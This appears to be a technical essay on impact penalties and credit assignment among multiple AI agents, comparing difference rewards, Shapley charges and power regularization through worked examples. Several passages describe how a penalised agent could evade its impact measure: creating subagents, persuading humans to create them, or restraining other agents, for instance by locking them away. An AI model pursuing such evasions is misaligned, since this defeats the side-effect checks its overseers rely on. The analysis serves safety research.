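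When two robots each carry such a measure, their penalties depend on what each rollout assumes about the other robot. If robot 2 keeps acting during robot 1's rollout, robot 1 is penalised for the broken vase when it pushes the vase within robot 2's reach. Robot 2 is penalised for the same damage when it breaks the vase. This avoids scapegoating, but the penalties add up to twice the damage. A designer who wants them to add up to 10 has to assign credit by dividing the damage between the robots. The reply is therefore right about a single penalised agent, but it does not help a designer who also wants the total to be correct.

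An impact measure that doesn't refer to a particular agent can still depend on one through its baseline. Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* shows that a stepwise baseline tied to one agent's inaction stops penalising that agent once it has created another. The first agent can then take the no-op forever, so the real world matches the baseline whatever the new agent does. A baseline of inaction from the beginning avoids this, provided that the deviation measure describes the world without referring to the agent, because the new agent's effects then count like any others. In the discussion of the post, one participant argued that inaction rollouts would penalise the first agent for the new agent's later effects at the moment of creation. Others doubted that this penalty would always be large enough to matter.

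Under Turner's iterative counterfactual, the penalty for making a new agent depends on how the designer classifies that agent. If it counts as a device, like the conveyor belt, it keeps running in the simulations and its maker is penalised for what it does. The maker is not penalised for the new agent's choices if it counts as one of the agents in $H$. Turner noted that $M$ could not create subagents directly under his scheme and that humans would have to create them. That is true if the new agent counts as a device, but $M$ then has a reason to persuade humans to create one.

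By the end of his 2018 analysis, Turner was less hopeful of finding a concise solution that avoided judgements about acceptable influence, though he had worked on the problem only briefly and thought he might have missed something. He guessed that any solution would either give the agents unequal information in the imagined world at each turn or use "some equivalent of the Shapley value", which averages the effect each agent adds over all the orders in which the agents could join. His iterative counterfactual uses only the order in which the agents really acted, so it does not penalise a robot that sets the vase up for another to break.

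## Charging each agent its marginal effect or a share of the total

Turner thought a solution might need the Shapley value, which economists have used for decades to divide joint costs. Engineers who train teams of learning agents often prefer the difference reward, which takes less computation and charges each agent for the harm that would not have occurred if that agent alone had behaved differently. When two robots earn rewards for risky actions, the Shapley value prevents damage in some cases where the difference reward does not, and the reverse is true in others.

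### The two rules

Difference rewards come from work by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer at NASA's Ames Research Center. They assume that a designer can score the whole group's performance with one number, $G$, and wants to give each agent a private reward such that agents pursuing their own rewards also raise $G$. One solution, as Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, explain, is to pay each agent the actual $G$ minus the $G$ that would have resulted had the agent made some fixed default move $c_i$. For harm, the corresponding charge is

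$$D_i(a)=H(a)-H(c_i,a_{-i}).$$

If the default is the no-op, this is the individual inaction charge, which was 10 per robot for the heavy vase and 0 for the light one.

For the Shapley value, imagine the agents joining one at a time and average the harm that agent $i$ adds over all possible orders. With $N$ for the set of $n$ agents and $H(S)$ for the harm when only the agents in $S$ act, the charge is

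$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[H(S\cup\{i\})-H(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before agent $i$. Two robots can join in only two orders, so each robot's charge is the average of its individual inaction and others-off charges, which is 5 for either vase. When three robots push a vase that needs only two pushes, both of those charges are zero, but the Shapley rule charges each robot $10/3$.

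Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, restate a classic uniqueness result for this rule. Only the Shapley value has all of these properties:

- Efficiency: the charges add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two agents that would add the same amount to every coalition pay the same.
- Contribution monotonicity: an agent's charge depends only on what it adds to each coalition, and never falls when those additions grow.

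The Shapley value also charges nothing to an agent that adds nothing to any coalition, so an idle robot pays nothing.

Computing the Shapley value exactly requires the harm for all $2^n$ coalitions, while the difference charges require only the real outcome and one hypothetical outcome per agent. For 20 agents, that is 1,048,576 values compared with 21. If the agents are interchangeable, the Shapley value needs only $n+1$ values, because only the size of a coalition matters. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) removes one language model at a time from a team, partly to reduce computation. A comparison in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* lists the Shapley value as too computationally demanding for a few hundred agents.

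### Why the difference charge gives the right incentive

Let robot $i$ earn a task reward $r_i(a_i)$ that depends only on its own action, and let the group's total be

$$W(a)=\sum_j r_j(a_j)-H(a).$$

Under the difference charge, robot $i$ receives

$$u_i(a)=r_i(a_i)-H(a)+H(c_i,a_{-i}).$$

Suppose it switches from $a_i$ to $a_i'$ while the others carry on as before. The last term doesn't contain robot $i$'s action, so it cancels:

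$$\begin{aligned}u_i(a_i',a_{-i})-u_i(a_i,a_{-i})&=r_i(a_i')-r_i(a_i)-\big[H(a_i',a_{-i})-H(a_i,a_{-i})\big]\\&=W(a_i',a_{-i})-W(a_i,a_{-i}).\end{aligned}$$

The robot gains exactly as much from the switch as the group does. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls rewards "factored" if they rise only when the whole system benefits. If robot $i$'s action also changes what other robots earn from their tasks, the designer has to take the difference in $W$ instead of in $H$ alone.

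Charging every robot the full joint total gives the same incentive. The payoff is then $r_i(a_i)-H(a)+H(\varnothing)$, and $H(\varnothing)$ cancels just as the other baseline did. The two charges create different incentives only when a robot can influence what the others do, because the difference charge subtracts the harm the others would have caused anyway.

In the light vase example, each robot earns a task reward of 3 for pushing the vase. Under the difference charge, a robot that pushes alone ends up with $3-10=-7$, but if the other robot pushes too, its charge drops to 0 and it keeps the 3. Robot 1 therefore gains by persuading robot 2 to push, although the group ends up with $3+3-10=-4$. Under the joint charge, robot 1 gets $-7$ whether or not robot 2 pushes, so it has no reason to recruit robot 2.

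The joint charge creates a different incentive problem, the clinginess seen with the joint inaction baseline. Suppose robot 2 would earn 12 by breaking the vase, a net gain of 2 for the group, and idle robot 1 can lock the vase in a cupboard but would lose 3 by doing so. Under the joint charge, robot 1 loses 10 if robot 2 breaks the vase, so locking it away leaves robot 1 better off by 7 and the group worse off by 5. Under the difference charge, robot 1 gains nothing by locking the vase away.

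Giving each robot the whole of $W$ as its reward, including the others' task rewards, would remove both temptations, because a robot could then gain only when the group did. Tumer and Wolpert call this a team game. In a large group, this reward is noisy because it depends much more on everyone else's actions than on the agent's own. In one of their experiments, 100 agents each decided whether to include a faulty measuring device in a set, aiming to bring the set's average error close to zero. Agents rewarded with the group's score had trouble learning and did worse than a simple search. The best results came from a difference reward, which is the group's score minus its average over the agent's possible moves.

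Difference rewards also did better than a shared reward in a recent test in a harder setting. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, trained teams of eight simulated firefighting agents. To compute an agent's difference reward, the simulator replayed a step without that agent's suppression but with the same random events. The burn score, an average of how long each part of the map burned, was 26.6% with the shared reward and 20.9% with the difference reward, and it was lower with the difference reward in all eight paired runs.

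That replay needs a simulator that can return to any moment. Moghaddasi also tested neural networks trained to estimate each agent's credit without replay. They predicted the team's results well, but their credit estimates for single actions were 9 to 42 times too large. A penalty based on such estimates could be far from $D_i$ even if the predictions of total harm looked accurate.

### When the penalty is a distance between states

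The proof works only if harm is a single number that the designer can subtract. Many impact penalties instead measure the distance between the actual state and the agent's own baseline state, so the baseline no longer cancels.

When the two robots slid the vase 5 cm in opposite directions, robot 1's charge was −5 measured as a difference in harm but 5 measured as a distance. If robot 2 slides the vase whatever robot 1 does, robot 1's push back makes the group 5 better off. The difference charge rewards robot 1 by that amount, while the distance charge gives it a reason to leave the vase where robot 2 put it.

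AUP's absolute value can discourage repairs in the same way, and relative reachability gives robot 1 no reason to make them.

A designer can restore the proof by measuring every outcome against the same reference world, the one in which all the penalised agents are idle. With $s(a)$ for the state that results from the joint action $a$, define

$$H(a)=d\big(s(a);s(\varnothing)\big)$$

and charge each agent the signed difference $H(a)-H(\varnothing_i,a_{-i})$. No agent's action changes $s(\varnothing)$, so $H$ is an ordinary number again. The joint inaction baseline then defines the harm and the individual inaction baseline assigns it. The price is that agents earn credit for repairs, and a robot that earns 10 for catching a falling vase benefits when others drop vases.

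### Two robots with a reward for acting

Suppose now that both robots earn a task reward for acting, and each chooses without seeing the other's choice. The damage is 10 and the penalty weight is 1. Each robot's reward is 3 for redundant harm and 6 for threshold harm. An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if neither robot can do better by changing only its own choice.

| Case | Who acts | Group total | Difference charge: payoffs | Shapley charge: payoffs |
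|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant harm, reward 3 | Both | −4 | 3 and 3 (equilibrium) | −2 and −2 |
| | One | −7 | −7 and 0 | −7 and 0 |
| | Neither | 0 | 0 and 0 (equilibrium) | 0 and 0 (equilibrium) |
| Threshold harm, reward 6 | Both | 2 | −4 and −4 | 1 and 1 (equilibrium) |
| | One | 6 | 6 and 0 (equilibrium) | 6 and 0 |
| | Neither | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

With redundant harm, the group does best if neither robot acts. The difference charge allows that outcome, but it also allows both robots to break the vase without being charged. This is consistent with the proof, because if only one robot stopped, the other would still break the vase and the group would lose a further 3. Neither robot therefore has a reason to stop alone. Tumer and Wolpert note the same limit in their own rewards, which lead to an outcome that no single agent can improve but that may be worse than one several agents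 could reach together. Under the difference charge, a robot acts if it thinks the probability that the other will act is above 0.7. Under the Shapley charge, acting lowers a robot's reward whatever the other does, so both stay idle.

With threshold harm, the group does best if exactly one robot acts. The difference charge produces this outcome because a second robot would be charged 10 for an action that gains it 6. If both acted, their charges would total 20, double the harm, but this total serves only as a deterrent, and at equilibrium neither robot is charged. Under the Shapley charge, the second robot is charged only 5 of the 10 in harm it adds, so both robots act and the group's total falls from 6 to 2.

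The difference charge does not determine which robot should act. Two identical robots that cannot coordinate might each act at random, and both are indifferent between acting and not acting when each acts with probability 0.6. The group's average total is then 3.6, which is still better than 2.

Other rewards give the same pattern. With redundant harm and a reward below 5, the difference charge permits a bad equilibrium because it leaves the harm uncharged, and the Shapley charge removes that equilibrium. With threshold harm and a reward between 5 and 10, both robots act under the Shapley charge when only one should, because the charge is too weak a deterrent, which the difference charge corrects.

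When two agents duplicate each other's harm, a rule that charges each its marginal effect penalises neither. Engineers may not mind this, because the same rule withholds credit for duplicated help. In Moghaddasi's firefighting example, two crews that treat the same cells in the same way both earn nothing, which encourages them to spread out.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, a zero charge for agents that make no difference to any coalition, and a property they call performance monotonicity all at once. Performance monotonicity requires that, with the others' behaviour fixed, an agent never pays more for behaviour that leaves the group equally well or better off. The light vase example shows the conflict, counting only harm. If both robots push, efficiency and symmetry require each to pay 5. If robot 1 holds back while robot 2 pushes, robot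 1 makes no difference and pays 0. The damage is 10 in both cases, so performance monotonicity would require robot 1 to pay the same in both. That requirement is open to doubt, since the lower charge for holding back is what removes the bad equilibrium.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also propose a compromise, average participation, that never charges more than the total. Applied to harm alone, it charges each robot about 1.67 when both break the light vase and 5 when both topple the heavy one. Both robots can then gain by acting together in either case, so the compromise has both faults in this game.

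### Larger groups and the choice of equilibrium

Under difference charges, every switch that benefits a robot also raises $W$. Therefore, if the robots in a finite group make such switches one at a time, they must eventually reach an equilibrium, and the outcome with the highest $W$ is always an equilibrium.

Shapley charges give a weaker guarantee. In *Sharing Non-Anonymous Costs of Multiple Resources Optimally* (2014), $n$ players choose which shared resources to use, and each resource's cost is divided among its users by the Shapley value. If each extra user adds less cost than the one before, as with redundant harm, the total cost in the best equilibrium is at most $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$ times the lowest possible total. If each extra user adds more, as with threshold harm, it is at most $n$ times the lowest possible total. For ten players, these factors are about 2.9 and 10.

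Comparing the worst equilibria can reverse the ranking. *Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2019) studies 20 agents sharing resources whose cost grows faster than the number of users, and designs a sharing rule that minimises the cost of the worst equilibrium. When cost grew with the square of the number of users, the worst case was 1.24 times as high under Shapley shares as under that rule, and 1.49 times as high under difference charges. So even when harm grows faster than the number of agents, the difference charge is safer only if the agents are likely to reach a good equilibrium.

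Fixing the total payment can also remove stability. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) considers a platform that divides a fixed budget among contributors, who each decide whether to join. If each contributor's cost is below the budget and newcomers add less to a larger group, payments proportional to marginal contributions always leave at least one equilibrium in which each contributor makes a definite choice. Payments proportional to Shapley values may leave none, so contributors could keep joining and leaving. Plain Shapley charges in the two-robot game don't have this problem, because they aren't rescaled to fit a budget.

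### Holmstrom's theorem on sharing a team's output

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) describes a related conflict in economics between dividing a total exactly and giving good incentives. Lecture notes by Border (2004), also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, give the full conditions under which no rule for sharing a team's output makes the best combination of efforts an equilibrium. At least two people each choose a level of effort. Their joint output rises smoothly with everyone's effort, with no increasing returns, and each person's cost of effort rises smoothly at a constant or increasing rate. People value money minus the cost of their own effort. The best combination requires some effort from everyone and leaves a positive surplus. Nobody can observe individual effort, so each person's pay $s_i(x)$ depends only on total output $x$, and the payments always add up to $x$.

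Smooth sharing rules fail because a person works the right amount only if an extra unit of output raises their own pay by a full unit. With $n$ people, total pay would have to rise by $n$ units for each unit produced, but only one unit is available. Border shows that rules with jumps fail too. Since nobody knows who slacked, any shortfall has to reduce every member's pay by enough to deter that member from slacking, and these reductions add up to more than the shortfall.

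The same arithmetic applies to harm. Suppose each of two robots gains $2\sqrt{w}$ from causing wear $w$ on a lawn, and the designer can measure only the total wear. The group does best when each robot causes $w=1$, which gives a total reward minus wear of $2(2-1)=2$. If the robots split the penalty equally, each robot's charge rises by only half of the wear it adds, so it chooses $w=4$. The total reward is then 8 and the total wear is 8, for a net of 0. Charging each robot for all the wear makes it choose $w=1$, but the charges then sum to 4 for a total wear of 2.

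Holmstrom's remedy is to stop balancing the budget. In Border's version, each member receives a bonus if output reaches the best level and nothing otherwise, and the bonuses add up to less than the output. In a firm, someone outside the team has to keep the remainder. An AI's penalty is a number in its reward, so nobody has to receive the surplus. A designer who cares only about incentives therefore has little reason to make the charges add up to the damage. Exact totals matter more when the charges draw on a shared impact budget or when real owners must pay for the damage.

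The theorem does not explain why the Shapley charge failed in the threshold game, because that charge depends on who acted as well as on the total. With the lawn, the Shapley charge would equal each robot's own wear, which is balanced and efficient. Balanced charges can also succeed with the heavy vase if the designer gives up symmetry. The designer can rank the robots and charge each one for what it adds to the harm of those ranked above it. Robot 1 then pushes at no charge and gets 6, robot 2 stays idle because it would be charged 10, and the group gets its best total. With the light vase and a reward of 3, the same ranking keeps both robots idle. The method fails when the ranking is bad, though. If robot 1 gains only 1 from pushing the heavy vase and robot 2 would gain 6, robot 1 still pushes and robot 2 stays idle, so the group gets 1 instead of 6.

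All these results assume that agents respond to their own payoffs. Malenfant (2026) tested this assumption in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, using a version of Holmstrom's problem. An agent could discover a hidden danger by checking, which meant giving up a reward of 0.35 and bearing a cost $k$. The discovery would bring its team of two a benefit of 1. With an equal share of that benefit, the agent gains only if $k$ is below 0.15, while the team gains if $k$ is below 0.65. As Malenfant varied the share and the cost, GPT-5.6 Sol switched between checking and not checking almost exactly where its own gain changed sign, with an average error of 0.013. Fable 5 checked in 97.9% of the cases where doing so left it worse off, although it understood the payoffs. A charge may affect the behaviour of a model like Fable 5 much less than the equilibria suggest.

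### The default action

The incentive proof holds for any default that doesn't depend on what the agent actually does. Suppose the default for the light vase is "push" and robot 2 is idle. Robot 1 gets no penalty for breaking the vase and a reward of 10 for leaving it alone. The two choices still differ by 10, so the incentive is unchanged, but the designer now rewards robots for every vase they don't break.

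This makes the no-op a less dangerous default than it is under a distance penalty. For the car on the highway, ordinary driving would earn a large credit under the difference charge, and safe driving would still be better than careless driving by the full difference in harm.

The default affects how easily agents learn. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari simulated people who each chose three of four music formats and preferred those their friends used. Replacing a person's choice with "no formats" gives roughly the Groves mechanism, a standard payment rule in economics. Replacing it with "all four formats" worked far better, although both defaults pass the incentive test. No one in the simulation could have chosen either default.

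*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) says that choosing a default "can be problematic" and describes the averaging method from Tumer and Wolpert's experiment as a way to avoid it. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) instead draws the default at random from the agent's own past actions, which suits robots that can move in any direction at any speed. This would be risky for an impact penalty. If half of a robot's past actions were pushes, it would be charged 5 on average, instead of 10, for breaking the light vase by itself. Its incentive on any one occasion would stay the same, because leaving the vase alone would earn a credit of 5. But the default would depend on the robot's earlier actions, so a robot that plans ahead could push more often now to reduce its later charges.

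### Who counts as a member

A robot's Shapley charge depends on who is listed as a member, while its difference charge is the same whoever else carries a penalty. Suppose a robot and a person push the heavy vase together. If only the robot is listed, the person's push counts as part of the surroundings and the robot is charged 10. If the person is listed too, the robot is charged 5 and the other 5 is assigned to the person, who carries no penalty. With the light vase, adding the person raises the robot's charge from 0 to 5. Listing people, or robots that belong to someone else, therefore changes how strongly the penalty deters the designer's own robots.

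The shares also depend on how the designer divides the system into agents. Suppose robot 2 consists of a camera program and an arm program, and it can push only if both work. If the designer lists the programs as separate agents, the three agents share the damage to the heavy vase equally, so robot 2's combined charge rises from 5 to 6.67. For the light vase, its combined charge falls from 5 to 3.33, because robot 1 can break the vase alone and neither program can. The split also affects difference charges. Each program is charged 10 for the heavy vase, so a controller that runs both would be charged 20 for damage of 10.

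Copies of the same software create the opposite problem. If one program controls both robots and always makes the same choice for both, neither robot can hold back on its own. Charging them separately for the light vase gives 0 each, because that calculation assumes one could have held back while the other pushed. Treating the program as a single member compares both robots acting with both idle. The penalty for breaking the light vase is then 10 and the reward is 6, so the program leaves it alone. With the heavy vase, the penalty would be 10 and the reward 12, so the program would push with both robots, since it cannot send just one. To reach the better total of 6, the designer would have to give the copies something that lets them choose differently, such as a different number on each robot.

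## Team games in which agents weigh each other's influence

The payoff comparisons above assume that agents know what each choice earns. Learning agents must discover this while the other agents are learning too, so any counterfactual about another agent keeps changing during training. Two experiments published in 2023 trained teams in which every agent's reward depends on such a counterfactual. Neither uses an impact penalty, since agents lose no reward for changing the wider world. Instead of inaction, the first uses the other agent's absence as its baseline, and the second uses the most harmful actions the other agent could take.

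### Lowering one's own reward according to others' impact

*Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi, 2023) tested a method called EMuReL in two games. In Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect, but apples grow only if somebody cleans waste out of a river, and cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more remain, and an area that agents strip bare never recovers. In both games, an agent gains in the short run by picking apples and leaving the cleaning or the restraint to others.

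Each agent $k$ estimates the environmental impact of every other agent $j$, meaning how different $k$'s surroundings would now be if $j$ had been absent a step earlier:

$$d_t^{k,j}=\tfrac12\Big\|\hat\phi\big(\phi(s^k_{t-1}),a_{t-1}\big)-\hat\phi^{-j}\big(\phi(s^k_{t-1}),a^{-j}_{t-1}\big)\Big\|_2^2.$$

Here $\phi$ reduces what $k$ sees to the features that agents' actions affect, and the neural network $\hat\phi$ predicts the next features from the previous ones and all agents' actions. To simulate $j$'s absence, Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi set the network weights for $j$'s action to zero, which gives $\hat\phi^{-j}$. They then rescale all impacts to lie between 0 and 1.

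The impact enters a reward based on inequity aversion, a model in which agents lose reward when their earnings differ from others'. To its reward from the game, agent $k$ adds a weighted amount of

$$i_t^k=-\frac{\alpha_k}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne k}\max\big(d_t^{k,j}w_t^j-w_t^k,0\big)-\frac{\beta_k}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne k}\max\big(w_t^k-d_t^{k,j}w_t^j,0\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of agents and $w$ is a running total of recent rewards in which older ones count less. The first sum represents envy and the second guilt. Ordinary inequity aversion has the same formula without $d$. In Cleanup, five agents felt only guilt, with $\alpha_k=0$ and $\beta_k=0.05$.

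Suppose $k$ and two teammates each have a recent total of 10, and the teammates' impacts are 1 and 0.2. Ordinary inequity aversion gives $k$ no penalty, because all three have earned the same. Under EMuReL the second teammate counts as having earned only 2, so that comparison contributes $-0.05\times8/2=-0.2$ to $i_t^k$.

This has the opposite effect to an impact penalty. Agent $j$ is not penalised for its own impact, and a larger impact reduces $k$'s guilt, so $k$ benefits when others change its surroundings more. The formula also ignores the impact of a teammate with no recent apples. Because $d$ multiplies $j$'s earnings, such a teammate counts as 0, and $k$'s guilt is the same towards a full-time cleaner and an idler.

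The table shows the total reward the teams collected at the end of training. Social influence, another comparison method, rewards agents for changing what others do.

| Game | Game reward only | Inequity aversion | Social influence | EMuReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 484.4 | 431.7 | 554.2 | 663.2 |
| Harvest | 622.2 | 494.7 | 475.5 | 685.5 |

Agents trained with EMuReL earned 54% more than those trained with inequity aversion in Cleanup and 39% more in Harvest. But inequity aversion did worse than the plain game reward in both games, and EMuReL beat the plain reward by only 37% in Cleanup and 10% in Harvest. The Harvest figures are averages of five runs with one standard training algorithm, A3C. With another, PPO, all four methods performed almost identically.

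Later papers also found inequity aversion weak in Cleanup. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), it failed to learn effectively, and in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), a version of it earned nothing with agents that had no memory. A different method in the second paper produced about 1,900 apples but left its poorest agent with none, which shows that a team's total is an incomplete measure of cooperation. EMuReL's agents specialised too. In recordings from the end of training, one agent cleaned the river and picked apples on its way back, while the others stayed in the orchard. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi report that earnings were about as equal as under the other methods.

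*Kindness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Alamiyan-Harandi, Hassanjani and Ramazi, 2023), a companion paper, makes it harder to say why EMuReL worked. Its method, KindMARL, compares a teammate's action with the other actions it could have taken, and multiplies the whole gap in earnings by the result. When a teammate has earned less, more influence increases $k$'s guilt in KindMARL but reduces it in EMuReL. KindMARL still earned 757.4 in Cleanup, against 470.9 for the plain reward in the same set of runs, and 678.5 in Harvest, close to EMuReL's score. Tests that removed parts of EMuReL showed that each part contributed. But two methods that use influence in opposite directions both did well, so the scores alone don't show that EMuReL's direction is the right one. Tuning also affected which method did better in a simulation of 16 traffic lights in Hangzhou. KindMARL beat ordinary inequity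 aversion at the usual settings, but after a search for the best settings of each, final travel times averaged 319.9 seconds with KindMARL and 309.1 with inequity aversion.

EMuReL shows that several agents can learn together when each one's reward includes a learned counterfactual about all the others. It cannot show whether such a reward prevents damage, because the most useful act in Cleanup, clearing the river, also has the largest impact. Free-riding in these games remains a problem for much newer agents. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested current frontier models on open-ended versions of both games, and none fully resolved either dilemma. One agent planned to harvest while relying on the others to clean. The agents saw only their own apple rewards, so they could overlook how much of the harvest they owed to the cleaners. EMuReL tries to estimate this kind of contribution.

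### Is absence the same baseline as doing nothing?

Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi stress that removing an agent is different from leaving it in place and having it take the no-op. To see how this would affect a penalty, write $H(a_{-i})$ for the harm that results if agent $i$ is not there at all. A charge measured against absence then splits into two parts:

$$H(a)-H(a_{-i})=\big[H(a)-H(\varnothing_i,a_{-i})\big]+\big[H(\varnothing_i,a_{-i})-H(a_{-i})\big].$$

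The first bracket is the penalty under the individual inaction baseline, and the second is the effect of the agent being present but idle. The two baselines agree only when that effect is zero.

Suppose robot 1 stands idle in a doorway, so robot 2 cannot get through to catch a falling vase worth 10. Robot 1's charge is 0 under the individual inaction baseline, because the no-op also leaves it in the doorway. The charge is 10 under the absence baseline, because robot 2 could have caught the vase if robot 1 had not been there. If robot 1 is instead leaning on a shelf that would otherwise tip over and break the vase, it gets a credit of 10 under the absence baseline and still gets 0 under the inaction baseline.

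An absence baseline can therefore penalise a robot for doing nothing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* lists a zero penalty for not acting among its reasons for choosing stepwise inaction. A penalty would be useful in the doorway example, since robot 1 could step aside, but a robot that could not move would be penalised for something it cannot change. With an inaction baseline, the penalty depends on when the inaction begins. If robot 1 had done nothing since the start, it would still be in its charging bay and the doorway would be clear, so a baseline of inaction from the start gives the same penalty as an absence baseline.

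EMuReL's calculation falls between the two baselines. Setting $j$'s weights to zero removes $j$'s last action from the calculation, but the network still receives the features of the previous state, which may reflect $j$'s position and earlier changes. The network is also trained only on steps in which every agent acts, so its output with $j$'s weights at zero may not describe a game without $j$. The result is closer to a measure of how much the prediction depends on $j$'s last action.

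For language models that only exchange text, removing an agent is nearly the same as having it do nothing. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* includes a set-up in which one model thinks about a problem before another solves it. The designers remove the thinker by having the solver answer without the thinker's output. A thinker that wrote nothing would have almost the same effect.

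*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) trains simulated attackers to expose weaknesses in a motion planner. For its counterfactual, it keeps the attackers in the scene but switches them to a background role, which avoids both an empty road and a stationary car in the middle of it. *MAGIC* (2026) replaces one agent's action with several valid alternatives rather than a single default, keeps the other agents' current actions fixed and compares the effects on its teammates. It then uses the measured influence as an extra reward, so it rewards influence that an impact penalty might discourage.

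### Penalising dependence on other agents

The second experiment concerns teams in which one member's failure could ruin everyone's work. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define the power of agent $j$ over agent $i$ as the reward $i$ would lose if $j$ acted as harmfully as possible towards it for one step:

$$\text{power}(i,j\mid s,\pi)=r+\mathbb E\big[U_i^{\text{task}}(s',\pi)\big]-\min_{a_j}\Big(r_{a_j}+\mathbb E\big[U_i^{\text{task}}(s'_{a_j},\pi)\big]\Big).$$

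Here $\pi$ contains all the agents' policies, $U_i^{\text{task}}$ is $i$'s future task reward, and $r$ and $s'$ are the reward and next state if everyone follows $\pi$. The subscript $a_j$ marks the values if $j$ takes action $a_j$ instead. Each agent maximises its task reward minus $\lambda$ times the power others hold over it, summed over the steps of the game. When an agent has several teammates, Li and Dennis average the teammates' power over it.

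In one small game, an agent earns 3 from action X or 2 from action Y. The other agent can cut the 3 to 0 by playing Z but cannot reduce the 2. If the first agent subtracts $\lambda$ times the loss the other could cause, X is worth $3-3\lambda$ and Y is worth 2, so it chooses Y, the safer action, once $\lambda$ exceeds one third.

Power measures the harm a teammate could do by departing from its policy, beyond any harm the policy already does. This gives very different results from a comparison with inaction. Suppose robot 1 values a vase at 10. If robot 2 could break the vase but its policy is to leave it alone, robot 2's power is 10 and its individual inaction charge is 0. If robot 2's policy is to break the vase and it can do nothing worse, its power is 0 and its inaction charge is 10.

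The penalty also falls on robot 1, the agent at risk, so robot 2 has no direct reason to give up its power. Robot 1 can reduce the penalty by becoming less dependent on robot 2 or by taking away robot 2's options. At $\lambda=0.25$, locking robot 2 in a cupboard would be worth 2.5 to robot 1. Agents under a clingy impact penalty gain from restraining others in much the same way. The experiments do not test for this behaviour.

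### An equilibrium when every agent is regularised

Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in any finite game with fixed payoffs, but here an agent's payoff depends on the policies themselves, through the power term. Li and Dennis therefore prove separately that every finite, discrete game has a power-regularising equilibrium. This is a set of policies in which every agent makes the best available trade-off between task reward and power in every state, given what the others do.

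Their proof constructs a second game in which, with probability $p$, an adversary takes control of one teammate for one randomly chosen step. If the game has only one step, agent $i$ expects

$$(1-p)\,U_i+p\,\min_{a_j}U_i(a_j)=U_i-p\,\big[U_i-\min_{a_j}U_i(a_j)\big],$$

which is its task reward minus $p$ times the power over it. The regularised game with $\lambda=p$ therefore has the same payoffs as an ordinary game, to which Nash's theorem applies. For longer games, Li and Dennis work backwards from the last step.

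They set $p=\lambda$ for games of any length, but over $T$ steps the adversary takes any given step with probability only $p/T$. The second game then matches a penalty of $p/T$ on the summed power, so it covers $\lambda$ only up to $1/T$. Larger values of $\lambda$, including the 0.25 that Li and Dennis use in a game of 105 steps, would need a further argument.

The second game can also be used for training, in a method called Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR). In each practice run, one agent learns while an adversary replaces a teammate's action with probability $\lambda$ at every step. The other method, Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM), calculates the power at each step and subtracts $\lambda$ times that amount from the reward. PRIM needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state and try the harmful action. SBPR is simpler, but when $\lambda$ is small the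 agent rarely meets an adversary and has few examples to learn from.

Li and Dennis compared the methods in a version of Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook soup. One agent handles onions and the other tomatoes, and a wrong ingredient spoils a pot. If one agent uses a nearby shared pot and the other its own distant pot, they make nine soups, but the second agent can spoil the first one's soup. If both use their own pots, they make eight. In a second version, the ingredients are chemicals, and mixing them causes an explosion that reduces the reward by 100,000. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.25 in the soup version and 0.0001 in the chemical version.

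| Version and method | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, task reward only | 104.9 | 217.1 | 203.8 |
| Kitchen, SBPR | 94.2 | 118.4 | 71.1 |
| Kitchen, PRIM | 94.4 | 86.0 | 76.6 |
| Explosion, task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosion, SBPR | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| Explosion, PRIM | 94.2 | 138.4 | 132.3 |

In the kitchen, PRIM's agents gave up 10% of their task reward and reduced the power over each agent by about 60%. With explosions, only PRIM avoided the catastrophic risk. At a weight of 0.0001, an SBPR adversary appears in about one in every hundred runs of 105 steps, and the result depended heavily on the training settings.

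Two agents can therefore learn together while both are penalised, and in these games they settled on a safer routine with a modest loss in performance. But they shared one task reward, so the experiments did not test agents with conflicting goals. The designers had also put the explosion's loss of 100,000 into the agents' reward, so avoiding the explosion did not test the penalty's intended use, which is to prevent damage that nobody thought to list.

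### Messages, coalitions and bystanders

*The Power in Communication* (Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi, 2024) extended the penalty to harmful messages. In one test, three predators searched a small grid for prey and shared what they saw. Predators trained to cooperate without the penalty always succeeded, but their success rate fell to 84% without messages and to 0% in a competitive setting with messages. Predators trained with the penalty always succeeded in all three conditions.

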